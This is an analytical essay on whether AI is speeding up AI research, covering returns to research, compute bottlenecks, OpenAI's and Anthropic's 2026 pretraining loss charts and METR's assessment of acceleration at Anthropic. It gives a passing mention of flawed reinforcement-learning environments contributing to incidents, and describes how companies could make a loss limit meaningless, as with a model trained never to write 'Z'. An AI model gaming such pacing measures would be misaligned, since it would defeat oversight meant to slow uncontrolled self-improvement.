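| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Much of the difference comes from how researchers measure effort. Ho and Whitfill estimated an r of 1.89 for language models by counting published papers. They also report that OpenAI's computing grew at a rate of 1.3 a year, its staff at 0.85 and its efficiency at 1.1. Computing takes about two thirds of the research budget, so total research input grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15. Dividing the efficiency growth of 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96. The estimate for the same field can therefore be above or below 1, depending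 on whether we count papers or a company's staff and chips.

Both ways of counting leave out people who contributed to language models. A count of language papers omits the researchers who developed "residual connections", which language models use but which came largely from work on computer vision. Counting OpenAI's staff leaves out the academics whose ideas OpenAI used. Ho and Whitfill think that academia's staff and computing have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies. Including them would therefore lower the growth rate of total effort and raise the estimate of r.

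Researchers also disagree about what counts as progress. Eth and Davidson began with an estimated r of 1.4 for training image-recognition systems. They thought that including improvements made after the main training, such as better prompts and tools, might double r, and that including new abilities might double it again. This led them to a range of 1 to 4. Tadepalli counts new abilities in his capability condition instead, so they don't raise his efficiency return.

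Their evidence from other kinds of software is less convincing. They found that the median algorithm for large problems became 28% more efficient each year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which would put r at 4. But most programmers have never tried to improve a basic algorithm, so this is weak evidence about the return to research. Eth and Davidson themselves advise treating it with particular caution.

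### The strength of the loop in 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether AI research had already begun to sustain its own acceleration. They assumed a return to research of 1, which means each doubling of efficiency needs twice as much research as the last. For progress not to slow down, each doubling must make AI companies at least twice as productive at research.

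The calculation uses the ECI to measure capability. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so for AI research to sustain its own acceleration, each point must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any gain from using AI for programming. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. At 9% per point, doubling efficiency makes research only about 48% more productive, so the next doubling would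 take about 35% longer with people and chips held fixed.

This is compatible with Tadepalli's results. His conditions describe the long run, when AI has taken over most research tasks, whereas the 9% is an average over a period when people still did much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to rise, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. AI research could be below the threshold now and cross it later without a breakthrough.

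### What a breakthrough would change

Suppose a breakthrough makes AI ten times as efficient overnight. In Tadepalli's equation for efficiency, ν = cA^η, this makes c ten times as large. The AI workforce grows tenfold and research speeds up, by as much as ten times if AI already does nearly all of it and no effort is duplicated. This is the one-off gain described in the opening section. Because c appears in neither condition, progress then accelerates or slows according to the same exponents as before, and no increase in c can turn a fizzle into an explosion.

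That result assumes that the breakthrough came from outside the usual supply of ideas. Many breakthroughs are ordinary discoveries that arrive early, and these raise A itself. Researchers then move further along the same curve, where the next ideas are harder to find. If r is 0.7 and λ is 1, a tenfold gain of this kind would leave efficiency growing at about 37% of its earlier rate, the same as if researchers had reached that point gradually.

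A breakthrough can turn a fizzle into an explosion only by changing η, μ, β, λ or σ. For example, a theory that predicted which training methods would work might lead to many new ideas and lower β. AI researchers who shared every result immediately might duplicate less work, which would raise λ. η would rise if each advance in technology cut running costs by more than the last one did.

On Tadepalli's central estimates, changes to μ and σ would not affect whether acceleration lasts. Doubling μ would raise the capability return from 3.45 to 6.9, but the efficiency return would still be 1.07, and the lower return determines the long-run outcome. If AI suddenly learned to do tasks that only people could do before, research would speed up while people were still the bottleneck, but the later acceleration would be no steeper.

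The difference between the two kinds of breakthrough also matters less when r is close to 1, which is where several estimates put it. At r = 0.7, the pace after a tenfold one-off gain returns to its old level after about eight doublings of AI efficiency. At r = 0.95, each doubling takes only 3.7% longer than the last, so the return would take about 63 doublings. AI would then be some ten billion billion times as efficient, and physical limits would surely have stopped progress before that. Someone living through this would see years of very fast progress and could hardly tell that it was slowing. If r were exactly 1, the faster growth would be permanent.

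Small changes to the exponents matter just as much near the threshold. Tadepalli notes that lowering the efficiency return by about 6% from his central estimate would prevent an explosion in the model. A breakthrough that raised r from 0.97 to 1.03 would allow one, but these data are too noisy to detect such a change.

Even a real change in the exponents may not last. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI gets very good at improving one part of the process. If training a model needs two kinds of calculation, each taking half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them, progress on that part might accelerate for a while. But even if that part eventually needed no computing at all, the other half would remain, so overall efficiency could only double. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's theoretical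 speed can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

They expect the largest gains from AI where companies can check results cheaply, such as making existing models run faster. Better designs for new models are harder to check, because a company has to train a model to find out whether a design works.

### Experiments need chips

Training models to test ideas takes a great deal of computing power, and in a software intelligence explosion the amount available is fixed. Tadepalli's model includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers. He names the computing power needed for experiments as one of the biggest potential obstacles that the model leaves out.

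Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how serious the obstacle is. AI researchers can keep making progress on the same chips if companies can easily replace experiments with more thought. But if every idea needs its own experiment, a million extra researchers will mostly be waiting to run theirs.

To find out which is closer to the truth, they looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. Their 27 observations each covered one company in one year. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which the ratio of computing to staff rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. Computing and labour can replace each other fairly easily if the elasticity is above 1, but each needs the other if it is below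 1.

Their estimate was 2.58 when they counted research computing directly. Computing had become much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of spending rose, as we would expect if computing can replace staff.

They then counted experiments close to the size of the largest models. These had become more expensive, because the models grew faster than computing got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as if they couldn't do without them. This measure gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

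If the elasticity is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still r > 1. If it is below 1, an explosion would require each advance in AI to make the next one easier to find, so that even a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. If the elasticity is exactly 1, more AI researchers always help, but only labour's share of the research budget counts towards r. If that share is a third, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, every value of r must be divided by three. Their estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63, and their estimates are then all below 1.

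The −0.10 is doubtful because Whitfill and Wu had little data on research computing. They assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs 10%. The 2.58 is doubtful too, because its calculation doesn't account for the possibility that testing ideas for a larger model takes larger experiments.

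One of Eth and Davidson's replies to the objection is that more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, so the condition for sustained acceleration is again r > 1.

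This works only if researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same size. If companies use each gain in efficiency to build a more capable model, and need to test ideas on something close to it, the number of useful experiments stays the same. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether an idea that works in a small model will also work in a large one.

Small experiments can be informative. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed saving of this kind is another one-off gain that doesn't remove the bottleneck. Researchers could run a thousand times as many experiments, but the number would then stop growing. For research to keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to get steadily better at learning from small experiments.

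AI researchers might be able to speed up progress without more chips. Eth and Davidson expect them to find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and get more out of the results. They could also concentrate on work that needs less computing, such as improving prompts and the software around a model. Even so, Eth and Davidson lowered their range for r from 1–4 to about 0.5–2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips, so their best guess includes both a fizzle and an explosion.

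A bottleneck can also allow much faster progress before it takes effect. Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a case with an elasticity of about 0.83, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress at most about 30-fold. Strictly speaking, this limit rules out an explosion, but a 30-fold speed-up would still fit a year of progress at today's pace into 12 days.

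Scarce chips could hold back progress in another way. As the previous section described, much of the measured gain from better algorithms appeared only as training runs grew. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example:

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where T is training computing and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms help until A catches up with T. After that, capability stays at T² until the company gets more chips, however brilliant its researchers are. But researchers may have found so many ideas of this kind because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they would have had more reason to look for ideas that work at the current scale.

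Ho and Whitfill think existing data can't settle much more of this, and they would like companies to run experiments on research itself. A company could randomly assign its teams different computing budgets and compare how many improvements they find. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

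### Exponents that can't stay constant

Tadepalli's model keeps its exponents fixed however advanced AI becomes and has no physical limit, so an explosion continues to infinity. In reality, there must be some best possible use of a given set of chips. Eth and Davidson point out that r has to fall to zero at that limit, because no amount of research can improve on it. An explosion that starts with r above 1 would slow down once r dropped below 1, possibly long before reaching the limit.

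The equation also has no minimum time for research. It implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress instantly. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many researchers as good as Alec Radford couldn't do that in five minutes. They would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Eth and Davidson think companies could shorten the wait. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could use a factor of ten to build a better model and the remaining factor of three to finish training in a third of the time. The wait would then delay an explosion but not prevent it, provided companies could keep cutting the training time with each new model.

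How long an explosion could last depends on how far away the physical limit is, so Chollet's question of how much room is left above human intelligence matters here too. Eth and Davidson see no reason for the limit to be just above the first AI that can do all AI research. They expect companies to train that AI with orders of magnitude more computing than a human brain uses while growing up, so training should have a lot of room to become more efficient. That is a reasonable argument about training, but Tadepalli's efficiency return depends on how little computing AI needs to run once it is trained, and the comparison with a child's brain doesn't tell us how far that amount can fall.

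## OpenAI's pretraining record: a slow curve that steepened in 2026

Outsiders who want to measure the return to AI research have to rely mostly on the models that companies release. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki gave them better evidence by publishing a chart of the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, including one unreleased model. He acknowledged that the chart would help competitors, but he published it because he wants AI companies to agree not to push the loss below a certain level until people are better at understanding and monitoring AI.

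The losses hardly changed between early 2023 and the end of 2025, then fell steeply in 2026. With diminishing returns alone, the largest falls would have come at the beginning.

### From log-perplexity to probability

OpenAI reports log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. It is the average of −ln p over the tokens of a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token. At a loss of L, the typical value of p (strictly, the geometric mean) is e^(−L), which is 40% at a loss of 0.91 and 47% at 0.76. A fall of 0.15 in the loss always multiplies the typical probability by e^0.15, or about 1.16.

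This improvement compounds over many tokens. Over 100 tokens, perhaps ten lines of code, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the correct text about three million times the probability that a model with a loss of 0.91 does. Much of any program is easy to predict, such as closing brackets and repeated names, so the gains are larger where prediction is hard. If four tokens in five are certain and the fifth accounts for all of the loss, the typical probability of the correct token in those difficult places doubles, from 1.1% to 2.2%.

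### Fast, flat, fast

OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The losses in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), and the dates for the named models come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Date | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
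| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 2026 | 0.76 | 47% |

Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models, excluding the unreleased one. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. At the new pace, loss falls by 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old pace.

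The slower figure averages two very different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by only 0.008 in the two years between GPT-4 and o3. The pace in 2026 was about 40 times that of those two years, but only twice that of the first year.

OpenAI could have achieved a lower loss during the flat period. GPT-4.5 reached 0.876 in early 2025, which Mowshowitz attributes to its larger size, but the loss was back up to 0.902 with o3 two months later. Mowshowitz dates the renewed improvement to GPT-5.3 and notes that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored about the same as GPT-4.5. Most of the fall in loss therefore came after April.

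A scaling law predicts that the loss will fall more slowly over time if a company multiplies its training computation by the same factor every year, because the reducible part of the loss shrinks by the same percentage each year. A reducible loss of 0.50 that shrinks by 10% a year falls by 0.050 in the first year, 0.045 in the second and 0.041 in the third. Steady growth in computation therefore would not explain a steeper fall.

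### Why did the loss fall faster?

OpenAI may have used several years of human research at once. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, recalls that pretraining kept improving in 2025 but was "boring", and that most of the attention went to reinforcement learning. If researchers kept finding better ways to pretrain models while OpenAI focused on reasoning, it would have built up a backlog of unused ideas. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe how such a backlog could form under Pachocki's limits. Companies would keep improving their algorithms without using them, and any company that later broke the limit could quickly return to something close to its old trend. Using the backlog brings a one-off gain, after which loss can fall only as fast as researchers find new ideas.

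A catch-up in training scale would be temporary too. With the α of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues found, we can estimate how much more computation OpenAI would have needed to get from GPT-4.5's 0.876 to 0.76. The answer depends on the irreducible error of the test, which nobody knows:

| Assumed irreducible error | Extra computation needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 times |
| 0.2 | 8 times |
| 0.4 | 20 times |
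| 0.6 | 350 times |

OpenAI could plausibly have bought enough chips for a fivefold increase. Buying enough for a 350-fold increase in under two years would have been very hard, so much of that increase would have had to come from better methods. The value of α is also uncertain, because it comes from small models trained on ordinary text.

New methods could have a lasting effect if they raised α, as the switch to transformers did. OpenAI hasn't said whether it found such a method, but Anthropic, the other leading company, seems to have relied heavily on better methods and data for its progress. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations each, and many with far less. Some of these models advanced the frontier, though McCandlish's figure doesn't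 cover Anthropic's unreleased models.

AI may also have helped to improve its own pretraining. In a December interview quoted in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki said that AI was not yet coming up with the main ideas or running a research programme, but was helping to turn ideas into something that worked, "by providing suggestions that weren't apparent to the human researcher". This help explains the models of late 2026 better than it explains the bend in February, because the models released that spring must have relied largely on work from 2025, when AI was much less useful to researchers.

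### Could the bend be an artefact?

Ord has suggested that the chart's shape might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured loss. One of his concerns is that recent models train on more code, so a test on code could exaggerate their general progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, checked this with 19 openly available reasoning models. He measured the losses of their underlying pretrained models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, using only text from after the models' training data ended. The three measures correlated strongly, and his results changed little whichever one he used. That is fairly reassuring, but OpenAI tested its models on its own code, which may resemble other code in their training data.

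Changes in how models divide text into tokens can also distort the comparison. GPT-4o used a larger set of tokens than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A larger set includes longer tokens, so the same text contains fewer of them and the average loss per token is higher. If a passage went from 1,000 tokens to 950, a model that predicted it as well as before would have a loss of 0.958 instead of 0.91. At that ratio, if OpenAI didn't correct for the change, GPT-4o's 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.859 on the old scale, and the flat period would have contained real progress. The switch would make progress in the earlier years look slower than it was, but it can't explain why loss fell faster in 2026, unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

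OpenAI says its test sample is small, as Mowshowitz notes. This is less of a problem for comparing models, because they all predict the same text, and an unusually hard sample would be hard for all of them. But a small sample could still over-represent the kind of code that recent models handle best.

The chart mostly uses release dates, which could also introduce error. If models released around February were six months old at release and the latest ones were only three months old, nine months of releases would cover twelve months of progress, and the fitted line would overstate the pace by a third. An error of this size is too small to explain a factor of seven.

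### What data would settle it

These causes can operate together, and we can't separate them using a chart of loss against time. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against the number of operations in each training run. If larger runs explain the fall, the new models should lie on the same curve as the old ones, but if better methods explain it, they should lie below that curve. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes two other useful measures: the share of AI research that AI performs and how companies divide their computing between uses.

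| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it | What should happen next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backlog of human ideas | Internal records show that researchers found the methods long before OpenAI used them | The pace drops when the backlog runs out |
| Larger training runs | Old and new models lie on the same curve of loss against computation | The pace drops unless training runs keep growing as quickly |
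| New methods | New models lie below the old curve | A lasting benefit to scaling if the gap widens in larger runs, otherwise a one-off gain |
| AI's own work | Each human researcher produces more improvements as AI does more of the work | The pace holds or rises if AI's help grows faster than ideas get harder to find |
| Measurement artefact | The bend disappears on other text, measured per character | No real change in pace |

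AI's help would not by itself mean a higher return to research, because it counts as extra effort in the growth models.

### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December, Kaplan replied with a chart of Anthropic's losses since Claude 1 in 2023, including three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model's loss was much lower, and that the model also scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, on the company's internal capability index. Each company measures loss on its own code, so we can compare how fast their losses fall but not whose loss is lower.

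Anthropic's loss has also fallen, which makes an artefact less likely, since a mistake in OpenAI's test can't have caused that. The two curves could still share a bias if both companies have trained their models on more and more code.

Kaplan agrees that loss is useful and considers it a much better measure of capability than total training computation. But he objects to using it alone, mainly because it doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, as the earlier comparison of GPT-4o and o3 showed. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. As 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains, a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

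Ivanov's data suggest that about half of the recent progress in open models came from something other than lower loss. He studied models with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to companies like OpenAI.

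Companies could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model trained never to write the letter Z could still be extremely capable, even though its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z because it would give that letter a probability of zero. Kaplan thinks companies could make their loss look worse while barely harming the model. He also worries that they would respond to a limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which he considers potentially more dangerous. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

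### When a test runs out of room

A year before OpenAI published its losses, El Louadi argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) that AI research was already showing strong diminishing returns. Between 2021 and 2025, annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. On these figures, a dollar bought about a twentieth as much progress in 2025 as in 2021.

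But nobody can score above 100% on MMLU, so gains have to shrink as models approach full marks. Consider a model that gets half the questions right, and suppose that the ratio of its right answers to its wrong ones doubles every year:

| Year | Right answers for each wrong one | Score | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% | – |
| 1 | 2 | 66.7% | 16.7 points |
| 2 | 4 | 80.0% | 13.3 |
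| 3 | 8 | 88.9% | 8.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 94.1% | 5.2 |
| 5 | 32 | 97.0% | 2.9 |

The model improves by the same factor every year, yet its gains shrink from 16.7 points to 2.9, much like the fall El Louadi reported. Gains can eventually shrink even when progress accelerates. If the ratio doubled in the first year, tripled in the second, quadrupled in the third and quintupled in the fourth, the gains would be 16.7, 19.0, 10.3 and 3.2 points.

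Spending still grew almost fivefold, so by this measure each dollar would have bought about a fifth as much improvement in 2025 as in 2021. That would be a far smaller drop in returns than the MMLU scores suggest.

A broader index avoids most of this problem because it can add harder tests as models master the old ones. Growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index sped up in 2024, while yearly gains on MMLU were shrinking. Epoch AI mentions a similar but smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons from October 2024.

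El Louadi also presented a smooth curve of falling loss as evidence that AI progress had not accelerated. He calculated the losses from the growth of training computation, using a scaling law from 2020, rather than measuring them. A curve calculated this way can't reveal a stall or an acceleration, both of which later appeared in OpenAI's measured losses.

### Has the return to research risen?

Pachocki's chart doesn't show how much research or computation went into each model, so we can't calculate returns from it alone. We can still ask whether OpenAI has exceeded its earlier trend or only caught up with it.

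With an irreducible error of 0.4, as before, GPT-4 had a reducible loss of 0.51, about 14% below GPT-3.5's 0.59 a year earlier. If OpenAI had kept up that rate, its loss would have reached about 0.70 by November 2026, or 0.67 with an irreducible error of zero and 0.73 with one of 0.6. Even after the steep fall, its actual loss was 0.76, slightly worse than all three. This trend comes from only two models, and OpenAI might not have been able to sustain that pace for almost four years. Even so, it seems more likely that OpenAI was catching up after a long pause than that it had found a permanently better way to do research. On the evidence so far, 2026 brought a large one-off gain, and a lasting increase in the return to research is possible but unproven.

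Pachocki expects further advances in pretraining, and wrote that AI "could conceivably" bring an avalanche of them as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. In the December interview, he said breakthroughs might arrive within months even if AI did not automate the whole process. He has seen OpenAI's unpublished research, so his view deserves some weight, but it is a forecast. The comparison with mathematics is imperfect, since a new pretraining method is much harder to check than a proof. A burst of discoveries could also use up the easiest improvements, leaving later ones as hard to find as before.

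According to overfeed.news, Pachocki also expects "further transformative capabilities" once the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. At that level, a model gives the right token a typical probability of about 50%, but there is no mathematical reason for new abilities to appear there. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

The next few models should make the pace clearer. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the rate METR found for 2026, but a year and a half at OpenAI's average rate since GPT-4, which is about 0.04 a year.

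## Anthropic's research in 2026: is AI already speeding up AI?

A chart of falling pretraining loss covers only one stage of building a model and doesn't show how much of the work AI did. The most direct evidence of AI's contribution is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, METR held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and METR accepted no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

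Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

### From benchmark scores to a rate of progress

METR compared how fast models' scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, rose before and after October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR dated unreleased models by the day they became available to most of Anthropic's employees.

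Anthropic's later scores rose 1.9 times as fast as its earlier ones (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), so in twelve months it made as much progress as it would have made in almost two years at its old pace. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of comments on METR's graph, gives the new trend as 29 points a year, which implies an old trend of about 15.

The interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumption about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. That assumption determines how much improvement a point represents at different places on the scale. If a point near the top represented only three quarters as much improvement as a point lower down, for example, the 1.9 would shrink to about 1.4. METR's alternative analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data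 about equally well. The top of the scale is also the hardest part to measure, because Anthropic's models are getting close to full marks on many of the benchmarks.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which could make the comparison with them misleading.

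### A jump, a steeper line, or both

The scores of Anthropic's public models alone have a simpler explanation: they jumped once with Claude Mythos, the first in a family of larger models, and otherwise rose at the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that this explanation was reasonable until METR published scores for unreleased models. Those scores kept rising steeply after the jump, and adding the latest ones raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay agrees that a jump alone no longer fits the data. But a jump followed by scores rising 1.63 times as fast as before fits quite well, so part of the 1.9 may be a one-off gain from building a bigger model.

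nostalgebraist's explanation, that Anthropic got its boost from reasoning training a year after OpenAI did, is harder to dismiss. nostalgebraist points out that the best score from any company has not sped up twice, which would have made progress four times as fast as the original trend. Nobody credited AI programmers with OpenAI's doubling in 2024, because they weren't good enough yet, so it is odd to credit them with a very similar doubling at Anthropic.

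METR partly agrees. It thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part when progress sped up in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the extra speed, perhaps 80%. If so, the other factors must have weakened while AI's contribution grew enough to replace them. That could easily have happened, since the gains from any new training method tend to shrink, but the public scores show only that progress was fast, not that its cause changed.

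### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

The 80% is a guess, and METR presents it as one. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Everything else together would have added less than 20% to the old pace.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It had a harder time separating AI's effect from that of other changes inside the company. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

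Measures of individual productivity are much higher than 1.7, but they are poor guides to the speed of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to convert the figure into research output using several standard economic models, and in all of them researchers' output more than doubled. Not all of his colleagues accept this result, which depends on a line of code being as good and as concise as it was before 2025. In an informal October poll, staff used emoji to vote on how much Anthropic's best internal model sped up their own work, and the average answer was about 12 times. METR treated the poll as very loose evidence.

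Most of this help goes to people who still run the research. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". People still do some of the most important tasks, so under Tadepalli's growth model they could still limit the overall pace.

### No bottlenecks in sight, and little to check

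*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR also observed no "strong diminishing returns."

This is a much weaker finding than constant or rising returns. With a return to research just below 1, progress would eventually slow down, but too gradually to notice in a year of noisy scores. Some bottlenecks may also appear only at higher speeds. For example, a company may have enough chips to run twice as many experiments but not twenty times as many.

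Outsiders can't examine how METR reached this conclusion, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR had sole control over its conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help competitors speed up their own work. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, forecasts for future models and METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI.

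Anyone can therefore dispute the fit of the published scores, but not the 80% figure or the finding about bottlenecks. Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, who has seen the evidence but also co-founded Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

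Readers have to trust METR's judgement, so the conditions it worked under matter more than usual. Partway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities. METR hadn't reached a conclusion on this, and shifting computing towards capabilities is one of the ordinary ways a company could speed up. One member of the METR team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review their work.

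In an earlier case, Anthropic's public risk report was less informative than the private version. The public report, released in August, described a significant speed-up from AI, but of less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

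### Why a doubled pace is not yet an explosion

If AI made research twice as productive and then stopped getting better at it, progress would speed up and then slow down again, because researchers would reach the harder ideas sooner. To see this, take a return to research of 1, so that each doubling of efficiency needs twice as much research as the last. Let the company's staff and chips together double its research effort every year, which by itself would double efficiency once a year. Then AI arrives and doubles the productivity of everyone's research. What happens next depends on how AI's help changes:

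| AI's help | Doublings in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at twofold | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| Starts at twofold and doubles every year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Starts at twofold and doubles whenever efficiency doubles | 2.9 | 5.8 | 11.5 | 23 |

In the top row, the company ends up one doubling ahead of where it would have been, and its pace returns to normal. In the middle row, the pace settles at twice the old rate, but only because AI's help keeps growing, reaching 16-fold by the end of the third year. The pace keeps accelerating only in the bottom row, and part of that acceleration comes from new staff and chips. If both were held fixed, the pace would stay at two doublings a year.

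The rows differ by less than a factor of two in the first year. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is about that wide, so it would be hard to distinguish a temporary boost from the start of an explosion using one year of scores, even if efficiency and benchmark scores rose together.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes the same point about the middle row and argues from the doubled pace that AI's help to researchers must already be very large. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

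Models improve through more training computation and better methods, and only the improvement in methods has sped up. If methods accounted for half of earlier progress, they have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If they accounted for two thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough. Cotra estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because she is uncertain how large the speed-up is and how much of it is due to AI.

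Researchers also need computing for experiments, and that has not sped up. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, which makes the rate of discovery proportional to the square root of labour. Finding better methods two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises the estimate to about ten times as much, as if each Anthropic researcher did ten days' work in a day, because several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas.

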